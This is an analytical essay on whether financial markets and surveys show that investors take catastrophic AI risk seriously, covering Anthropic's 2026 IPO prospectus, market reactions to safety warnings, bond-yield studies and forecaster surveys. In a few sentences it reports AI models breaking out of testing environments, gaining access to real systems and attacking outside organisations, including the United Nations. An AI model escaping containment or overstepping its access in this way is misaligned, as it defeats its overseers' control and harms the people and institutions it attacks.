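Journalists mostly found Anthropic's risk factors extraordinary. Nolan called them "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company planning to go public, and Mills wrote that no other company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling AI as a routine problem, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety.

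Anthropic's document is extreme for a prospectus, since most companies warn about competition and the economy, but mild compared with what some of the company's own people say. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while the prospectus says only that some people have concerns.

Mowshowitz slightly overstates his point about the passive voice. In a second passage, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, Anthropic states more directly that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless companies develop and deploy it responsibly, and adds that it can't promise its efforts to prevent this will succeed. But he is right that neither passage gives investors any idea how worried the company is.

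Anthropic had reasons to sound both alarming and reassuring. Its lawyers wanted protection from lawsuits, which favours long and frightening lists of risks, while the people selling the shares wanted the company to look like a sound business. The company can serve both aims by mentioning every danger without stressing any. Warnings may also help its sales, since KSAT notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. Readers can't tell from the text alone which motive shaped a given sentence.

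### Other companies' filings

The length of a prospectus's risk section is hard to interpret. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had 38 pages of risk factors in a prospectus of more than 250 pages, according to KSAT. Those pages also had to cover its rocket business. Nothing about the technology suggests that xAI's models are far safer than Anthropic's, as the page counts would imply if length measured danger. The difference in length more likely reflects what each company's managers and lawyers chose to discuss.

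Mills's word counts are another reason not to rely on the length of a risk-factor section. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, and Meta's ran to 15,600 when it went public as Facebook in 2012. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, though hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause human extinction.

Investors can't yet compare Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's, because OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially in June, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company could be ready to list in 2027, according to the same article. When the prospectus becomes public, the useful comparison will be whether OpenAI says that AI could escape control, whether it reports its own incidents, and whether it states these dangers in its own name.

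### The price and the first day

Anthropic planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 but raised the price to $83 because demand was strong. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Harrison Rolfes said investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). By then, PitchBook valued the company at $79 a share, or $1.42 trillion. It expected 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as rules that stopped existing shareholders from selling expired in stages.

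The weeks before the sale offer a rough test of whether the warnings affected what investors would pay. By 29 September, reporters had seen a draft prospectus that included the words about existential risk. In early October, The Paypers reports, prospective buyers still thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. The estimates were highest just after the warning became public and fell after financial news. But the public prospectus appeared at about the same time as the financial briefing, so the dates can't fully separate the effect of the warning from that of the briefing.

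Someone who planned to sell on the first day had almost no reason to think about catastrophic risk, so we can't conclude that buyers thought the risk was small. Even if she believed there was a 20% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance on any one day would be about 0.06%, an expected loss of about 5 cents on an $83 share. By the close, the share had gained $14.17. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that investors traded $86 billion of shares that day. At about $100 each, that is around 860 million shares, compared with 980 million in the public sale. Some shares may have been traded several times, but many of the day's buyers were clearly not planning to hold them for decades.

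The order figures also exaggerate demand. An investor who wants 1,000 shares and expects to receive a sixth of her order has a reason to ask for 6,000. The Irish Times reports that about half of the institutions that applied received nothing. An order book records only the people who want to buy, so it omits any investor who refused because she thought the company was dangerous.

Long-term buyers could also have taken the danger seriously. Suppose one of them thought the shares would be worth $115, close to that day's highest price, if there were no chance of catastrophe. On Rolfes's rates, a 2% yearly chance of losing everything would reduce that to about $85, still more than the offer price. That yearly chance adds up to about 45% over thirty years, so she could think the company only slightly more likely than not to survive that long and still place an order. She might worry about how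 Anthropic uses her money, but the founders control just over half the votes, so she couldn't do much about it as a shareholder.

The sale also gave some banks a reason to be enthusiastic. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley will each collect more than $110 million in fees, according to The Irish Times. When their analysts publish opinions on Anthropic, they will have the conflict of interest that Michaely and Womack studied.

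Strong demand does suggest that few long-term buyers expected catastrophe very soon. A buyer who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year would value a share at $83 only if they thought it would be worth about $300 without that risk. Some optimists may have believed that, but $300 is more than twice the highest price paid on the first day.

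## What market prices show

Anthropic's first-day share price alone is poor evidence of how investors see the risk of extinction, because nobody can know what the shares would have sold for if no one had ever warned about it. Price changes can be more informative. An event study compares how prices moved around a dated piece of news with how they would otherwise have moved. An informal one is possible for September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher and then Anthropic's chief executive issued warnings within a week, and AI shares moved very differently after each.

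### What an event study can identify

Suppose a famous scientist warns that AI is dangerous, and that day a chipmaker's shares fall 3% while the market falls 1%. If the shares usually move twice as much as the market, they would probably have fallen 2% anyway, leaving 1% that the warning might explain. But if they often rise or fall 2% on ordinary days for no obvious reason, the remaining 1% could easily be chance. Researchers therefore prefer to average over many events, so that unrelated news can cancel out.

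Even a clear fall in market prices can be interpreted in several ways. A 2% fall could mean that investors see an extra 2% chance of losing everything, or an extra 20% chance of losing a tenth of their money.

An event study also measures only changes in belief. The price won't move if investors already agreed with the scientist or consider the scientist a crank.

### The resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon posted his "gambling with our lives" warning on X as he resigned from Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (ASCII.jp, 2026, *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ*).

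Chip shares had risen strongly that Tuesday. dpa-AFX's *Dow mit schwachem Wochenauftakt* reported that traders credited OpenAI's recent announcement of a more powerful model. Chip shares rose again on Wednesday, the first full trading day after Coxon's warning. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 0.37% and the chipmaker AMD gained 3%, according to The Business Times' *US stocks* (2026).

The S&P 500 fell by 0.48% that day, but reporters blamed oil at over $100 a barrel and rising interest rates. On Thursday it fell by another 0.6%, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) also attributed to oil. It recovered on Friday, and the index levels in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026) imply that it ended the week only 0.2% below its Tuesday close.

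Other AI news moved shares that Wednesday. Meta rose by more than 6% after releasing an AI assistant, and Alphabet fell by 2.3% after saying it would invest at least $15.1 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland. Investors were clearly paying attention to AI, but a warning of extinction that a senior colleague had publicly endorsed had no visible effect on chip shares or the wider market.

### The call to slow down

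On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported him. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world.

The figures below come from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

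| Shares | Connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Owns part of OpenAI | −11% or −13% (reports differ) |
| Intel | Makes chips | −6% |
| ASML | Makes machines for chip factories | −6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Tracks chipmakers | −5.9% |
| AMD | Makes AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | Leading maker of AI chips | −3.4% |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips for other companies | −1.2% |
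| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −0.5% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | Sell software that AI might replace | +4% to +7.4% |

### Lost sales or extinction?

The pattern looks much more like fear of lost sales than fear of extinction. Chipmakers would lose orders if companies trained fewer large AI systems. Shares in ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday had been falling because investors worried about competition from AI companies, and a slowdown would give the three businesses more time to adapt. Investors who had just begun to fear extinction would have had no reason to buy Adobe. Rising stocks in the S&P 500 also outnumbered falling ones that day, by 1.3 to one.

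A modest chance of delay is enough to explain Nvidia's fall. At a discount rate of 10%, a company would lose about 9% of its value if all its profits arrived one year late. Nvidia's shares would therefore fall by 3.4% if investors came to believe that the chance of such a delay was slightly more than one in three. Such a belief may have been too pessimistic. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no "material slowdown" in growth, because companies could continue to sell their existing models.

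An extra 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would cut the value of the steady electricity company in the earlier valuation example by about 2%. Extinction would affect nearly every company, and if the whole S&P 500 responded similarly, Monday's fall would correspond to an extra chance of only about 0.02% a year, or 0.7% over thirty years, even if oil and interest rates explained none of it. But this calculation assumes that frightened investors would sell their shares to spend the money sooner. If they saw nothing better to do with the money, share prices could hold steady even if their fear had grown by much more than this.

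Fear of a disaster that most people survive would be harder to distinguish from fear of lost sales. A serious AI accident could lead governments to ban further development, which would hurt chipmakers and help software companies in the same way. Some of Monday's sellers may have thought such an accident had become more likely. TSMC's small fall doesn't quite fit either explanation, since it makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

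The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds also briefly passed 5% on Monday for the first time since 2023. Rates had already been rising for a month, which The Standard attributes to inflation, heavy borrowing and worry about government debt. Fear of extinction should also push rates up, according to the interest-rate equation, but these ordinary causes could explain the rise without it.

### What else differed between the two warnings

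Chip shares rose after Coxon warned of extinction and fell after Amodei asked for a slowdown. This supports the interpretation that investors were reacting to expected lost sales, but the two warnings also differed in other ways.

The most important difference between the warnings is who gave them. Unlike a researcher who resigns, chief executives can reduce their companies' chip orders. They may also know more about the danger, so their warning could have changed investors' beliefs about both sales and safety. A better test would be how prices move when a chief executive warns of extinction without proposing to slow down. Amodei had in effect given such warnings for years by estimating the risk, but no one seems to have measured how prices moved when he did.

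Altman also said it was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public and that the company would not do so in 2026. That would have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders even if nobody had mentioned safety, so SoftBank's fall is the least useful number in the table. Traders also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday, and oil had come close to $110 a barrel during the morning. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* mentions reports that Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which investors could have taken as good or bad news for Nvidia.

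Some investors may have doubted the chief executives' sincerity. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. If most investors agreed with him, they might have expected the leading AI companies to become more profitable. Neither company was publicly traded yet, so there were no public share prices to show whether investors expected this.

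### Before and after the sell-off

The fall did not last in the wider market. By Friday 25 September, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was 3.4% above its close on 14 September, judging by the figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/30/2026* (2026). Investors may have decided that the companies would not slow down much, or moved on to other news. Chipmakers are only part of the index, though, so they may have recovered more slowly.

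*Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked the fall in share prices on 28 September to the war with Iran and to a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations. But over the three days to 30 September, the S&P 500 lost 1.2% and the Nasdaq, which depends more on technology, lost 0.8%. If fear of AI had been the main cause, the Nasdaq would probably have lost more than the S&P 500.

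AI systems had also attacked outside organisations during the summer. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. These incidents were arguably better evidence of danger than anyone's opinion, yet the S&P 500 reached a record high on 13 August, and chip shares were still up by about two thirds for the year just before Amodei's essay. Prices may have dipped on the days of the announcements, but not by enough or for long enough to interrupt the boom.

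Formal research has examined the release of new AI models, but nobody seems to have published a formal event study of warnings about AI safety.

### Bond yields around new AI models

A company's share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently. Andrews and Farboodi concentrated on US government bonds because their payments are fixed, which makes changes in their prices easier to interpret. They measured yields, meaning the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it is repaid.

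The paper's 2025 version covers 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. It compares bond yields 15 trading days before each release with yields up to 15 trading days after it. Yields on most of the bonds fell, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The result was similar, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The result is fairly strong when measured over 15 trading days on either side of a release, since one this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. It is weak over 30 days on either side, where the figure was 13%.

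Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13, where forecasters moved the date further away. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 hardly responded to either group.

The fall in yields is surprising, because yields should have risen if new models had made investors more afraid of extinction or more confident of rapid growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall could mean that the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or their forecast of yearly growth in consumption by about 0.05 points. Bond prices can't show whether the extreme outcome was extinction or limitless abundance.

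These changes are implausibly large when added together. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance that investors assigned to an extreme outcome would have dropped by 2.9 percentage points. They would therefore have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over thirty years. That is hard to reconcile with the thirty-year real interest rate at the end of 2022, which was only 1.6%, because a chance that high should have been enough to push the rate above that level.

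Andrews and Farboodi have a further reason to doubt that changing fears of extinction fully explain the bond price changes around the releases. If extinction becomes more likely, ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date should lose value in the same proportion. However, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones around the releases. Investors must therefore also have changed their beliefs about futures in which people survive, perhaps about inflation.

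### Other reasons for yields to fall

Maresca's model of unequal gains is one explanation for falling yields. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI went to people who save most of their extra income, since they would want more bonds.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, offers a more hopeful explanation for falling yields. Faster growth increases tax revenue much more than it increases government spending, so good news about AI makes the US government better able to repay its debts. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of those debts. If so, yields could have fallen because investors had become more optimistic about AI.

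If the government had become a safer borrower, insurance against its default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price around the releases. Fear of a survivable disaster could also have lowered yields. Their simple model gives little weight to greater uncertainty as an explanation, but it makes strong assumptions about how uncertainty affects saving.

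The result also depends on which AI models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases but rose by about the same amount around 23 open ones, so the change for the two groups combined was roughly zero. AI progress as a whole may therefore have had little effect on yields, and the large total that Andrews and Farboodi calculated may come from leaving out most open models.

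Some people who fear AI consider open models especially dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. The rise in yields around open releases is therefore consistent with fear of extinction. But open models might also encourage many companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would also raise yields. Björkegren warns, too, that the release dates may have coincided with unrelated market movements.

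The bond research does not settle what investors believe. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, concluded that investors do take the possibility seriously, since bonds with no direct connection to AI seem to respond to it. The blog Marginal Revolution answered the title's question with "No". The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because investors could pay close attention to AI while becoming less inclined to expect anything extreme.

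### Earlier fears of nuclear war

Investors faced a more immediate threat to civilisation in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy told the public on the evening of Monday 22 October. American shares fell 2–3% the next day and had recovered by Wednesday's close, four days before the crisis ended. In *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (2022), the economists Richard Burdekin and Pierre Siklos found a muted response to the crisis in American, Canadian and Mexican shares.

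During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If investors had agreed, and had expected a war to make shares worthless but leave cash useful, share prices should have fallen by at least a third. Investors may have thought war was much less likely than Kennedy did, or they may have realised that cash would be useless after a nuclear war and that there was little time to spend it beforehand. The small fall in share prices fits both explanations, so it doesn't show that investors were calm.

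The weaker performance of companies based in likely target cities is more revealing, because it shows that the threat affected prices when investors could gain by acting on it. The risk of an AI disaster would affect prices in the same way if the disaster would hurt some companies much more than others.

The 1962 crisis is an imperfect comparison with AI. The danger was public for less than a week, and everyone could see when it was over. People who fear AI expect the danger to grow over years, which gives them much more time to change how they spend and save.

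Joel Slemrod looked for that slower response. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he compared American saving with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of atomic scientists think the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved less when the clock stood closer to midnight. In a 1990 study, he compared countries and found that the private saving rate was about four percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was ten points higher.

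These results support the theory that people who expect a catastrophe spend sooner, and an effect that large would be easy to see in national statistics. But a comparison of countries can't establish the cause. Pensions, taxes and age structure also affect saving, and there are too few rich countries to control for every difference. The clock reflects the judgement of a few experts and moves rarely, so it could match changes in saving by coincidence. People might also save less because they expect a war to destroy their property, even if they expect to survive. Someone repeating Slemrod's study for AI would do better to follow the same people for several years and see whether those who become more worried save less.

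### Which explanations the prices can separate

We can't tell from share prices why the market stayed calm after Coxon's resignation. Investors may have rightly thought the risk was small. They may have been frightened but seen no trade that would pay off after extinction. Or they may already have taken Hubinger's estimate into account, since Anthropic's staff had been giving similar ones for years.

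Prices are slightly more useful for testing whether investors are hiding their fears. A fund manager who publicly dismisses the danger can still sell AI shares without explaining why. If many managers secretly expected an AI disaster that most people would survive, and the summer's incidents had made them more worried, their selling should have pushed AI shares down. The record prices in August suggest that few acted on such a fear. Managers could still have expected the disaster to be years away and planned to sell later, as hedge funds did with technology stocks in the 1990s.

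Market prices don't show whether investors believe the risk from AI is small because they want to or because they have judged it correctly. An investor who has talked herself into thinking AI is safe will buy the same shares at the same price as one who reached that view by studying the evidence.

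## What investors, executives and forecasters say when asked

Hardly anyone has asked investors directly about catastrophic risk from AI, though their answers should reveal more about their beliefs than share prices do. Regular surveys of investors cover markets, and most people who have estimated the probability of catastrophe are AI researchers or forecasters.

### The risks that fund managers name

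Every month, Bank of America asks about 200 fund managers to name the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would cause very large losses. The table's April figures come from *Bank of America* (2026), the August figures from 许's *美银全球基金经理调查*, and the September figures from 卜's *美银基金经理调查*. The November figures come from Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026), Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* and Kommersant's *Bank of America*.

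| Survey dates in 2026 | Managers | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| April | 193 | Geopolitics 44% |
| 7–13 August | 203 | AI bubble 32%, disorderly rise in bond yields 27%, second wave of inflation 25% |
| 4–10 September | 190 | Bond yields 33%, AI bubble 28% |
| 6–12 November | 169 | AI bubble 34%, credit trouble at the hyperscalers 31%, bond yields 13% |

None of these answers is a catastrophe caused by AI. Press reports list only the most popular answers, so they don't show whether managers could have chosen AI catastrophe. If each manager named only one risk, the three leading answers leave at most 16% who could have chosen it in August and 22% in November. A manager who privately feared an AI catastrophe might still have answered "AI bubble", since the bank's question is about markets and she can do something about a bubble.

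Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, when many managers had probably already answered that month's survey. The October survey is a better test because by then Dario Amodei had asked the industry to slow down and OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Rising bond yields still came first, and the share of managers naming an AI bubble had fallen to 23%, Kommersant reports.

The managers were willing to criticise the industry. In November, those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Yet managers who held more technology shares than the index outnumbered those who held fewer by 12 points. Owning the shares evidently did not stop managers as a group from reporting an unwelcome financial danger. However, the published results don't link managers' answers to their holdings,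 so those who named the bubble may have been those who owned the least.

### What investors told Axios

In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* asked four people in finance about extinction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. "They're not looking at, you know, does this company end civilization?" he said, adding that the question doesn't necessarily come up in his meetings. His account is evidence of what his clients and colleagues discuss, but not of what they would say if someone raised the question.

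Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue, given how fast the AI companies had grown. Axios itself adds that the danger may even help those companies, because businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. That reasoning works for hacking, since a bank can buy better software to keep attackers out, but not for extinction, which no customer can buy protection against.

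The investor Paul Kedrosky thought opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company, which would dilute their own. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had estimated the odds of disaster. But Malek said he worried far more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He compared such failures to the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company.

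Nobody in the Axios article gave a probability of extinction. Malek could put the chance at 0.01% or 5% and still worry more about software failures, which he can price and perhaps avoid. Four people chosen by reporters aren't a representative sample of investors, but their answers fit the theory that investors pay little attention to extinction because they can't trade on it. Axios similarly concludes that existential risk is hard to hedge.

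### Chief executives in 2023

Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 chief executives in June 2023, most of them from companies that buy AI rather than build it. Eight percent said AI could destroy humanity within five years, and another 34% said within ten. The remaining 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried.

These numbers don't show how likely the executives thought AI was to destroy humanity, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability. The poll also asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe, and 58% said they were not. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16% said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the warnings were not overstated. Perhaps they had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or perhaps they answered quickly. The poll is also more than three years old, and everyone in it had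 chosen to attend a Yale event. Still, it is evidence against the idea that business leaders never think about the danger.

### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants gave their own estimates, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

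| Median estimate for 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The median AI specialist thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. Even without the top and bottom 5% of answers and seven answers of exactly zero, individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

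The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

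| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An investor could accept even the rapid-progress figures and still pay almost as much for AI shares, although a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is very large for the people who might die. That chance is about 0.2% a year, which on Harrison Rolfes's assumptions would lower Anthropic's value by about 3%, even if the catastrophe made the company worthless.

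The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected cyberattacks or failures in critical infrastructure, which is close to Malek's concern about operational failures. Superforecasters therefore do not dismiss every danger from AI.

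### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. To reach researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

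Respondents to the main question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in the 2023 survey, which is described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

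The median doubled while the mean barely moved, probably because people favour round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to one of these outcomes, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. These shares are more reliable than the median, which would have dropped below 10% if two in every hundred researchers had answered 5% instead of 10%.

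Besides extinction, the question covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. It also has no deadline, so a researcher who thinks the disaster would come in 2150 could answer 20% without contradicting a forecaster who says 1% by 2100.

Differently worded questions give very different impressions of what AI researchers think. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers in early October, in which 30.4% found it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a person can consider a 5% risk plausible and still worry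 more about fake videos.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who respond to surveys about AI's future may be more worried, or more impressed by the technology, than people who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey as alarmist. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its method, and the 2023 survey found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But that check grouped researchers by traits such as country and career stage, and couldn't show whether those who didn't respond held different opinions.

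Self-selection could make worry look much more common among researchers than it is. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were five times as likely to reply, it would be about 17%. Self-selection would have to be extreme to produce the 51% figure if only a handful of researchers were worried. It can be extreme at public events. The audience at a Harvard discussion of existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the discussion began.

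### Do people with more to gain report less risk?

The available estimates of catastrophic risk from AI don't follow the pattern we would expect if financial stakes largely determined belief. In that case, people who own the most AI shares would give the lowest estimates, and people with nothing to gain would give higher ones.

| Group | Financial or career interest | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
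| Anthropic's Evan Hubinger | Works for an AI company | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Mixed | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Mixed | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | No special stake as a group | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
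| Leaders in existential-risk work, February 2026 | Careers devoted to the danger | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |

Hubinger is not alone. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and many work on safety, so they can't show what a typical employee thinks. They do show that people can draw a salary from an AI company and still give a very high estimate under their own names. (Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to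 be suspicious of her because the company pays her.)

This is evidence against a strong version of the incentive theory but doesn't rule out a weaker one, because AI companies attract people who already expect AI to be powerful. Suppose owning AI shares cuts everyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 40%. People who expect extremely powerful AI would say 20% without shares and 12% with them, while people who expect an ordinary technology would say 0.5% and 0.3%. If 90% of AI company employees but only 10% of outsiders expect extremely powerful AI, employees with shares would average about 10.8% and outsiders without them about 2.5%. The employees would look much more worried even though owning shares had made each of them less worried.

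AI researchers in companies and universities have similar training, so comparing them should help show how incentives affect their views of risk. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left them and nine in universities. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

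The company researchers' belief in explosive growth suits their financial interests, because it implies that their shares could become enormously valuable. But it also makes AI sound more dangerous. A stake in an AI company might therefore encourage an employee to believe that AI will be powerful but not deadly, and the overall effect on her estimate of the risk is unclear. The study provides only limited evidence about this, because 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues asked about the speed of progress and about risks in general rather than comparing each group's probability of extinction.

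The AI Impacts survey is much larger, but it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. The Forecasting Research Institute's published results for its panel don't separate experts by employer or by what they own. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether financial incentives affect people's answers.

Investors are missing from the table because no published survey seems to have asked a large group of them for a probability of AI catastrophe. The general public has been asked more directly. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from 13 to 15 September. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and an average of 12% thought it almost certain to do so. "Moderate" might mean 2% to one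 person and 40% to another, but asking fund managers the same question would at least show whether their answers differ from the public's.

### How much weight the superforecasters deserve

The superforecasters are the best evidence for the view that incentives do little to explain why people discount catastrophic risk from AI. They have strong forecasting records and no special financial stake in AI, and after months of hearing arguments for concern, they still put the probability of extinction from AI below 0.5%. Most presumably own some technology shares through pensions or index funds, but so do most university researchers. If disinterested people with good judgement reach a low estimate, a fund manager could honestly reach one too.

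Forecasters' track records, though, come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and over such short periods, expecting little to change is often a good strategy. The records also can't include forecasts of extinction, because nobody can score those.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now resolved. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025, so both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. Fast progress could still be safe, so this doesn't make their estimate of extinction wrong. But the experts on the 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely, so a forecaster who shares their view and has underestimated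 progress should also raise her estimate of the danger.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

A useful survey would randomly sample fund managers, analysts, AI company employees and university researchers. It would record what each person owns, including shares they can't yet sell, and how their pay depends on AI. Everyone would give two probabilities for the same deadline, one for extinction and one for a disaster that most people survive. The questions would need exact wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism over a question that asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later judge progress to have been rapid. The institute first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities, but has since corrected this.

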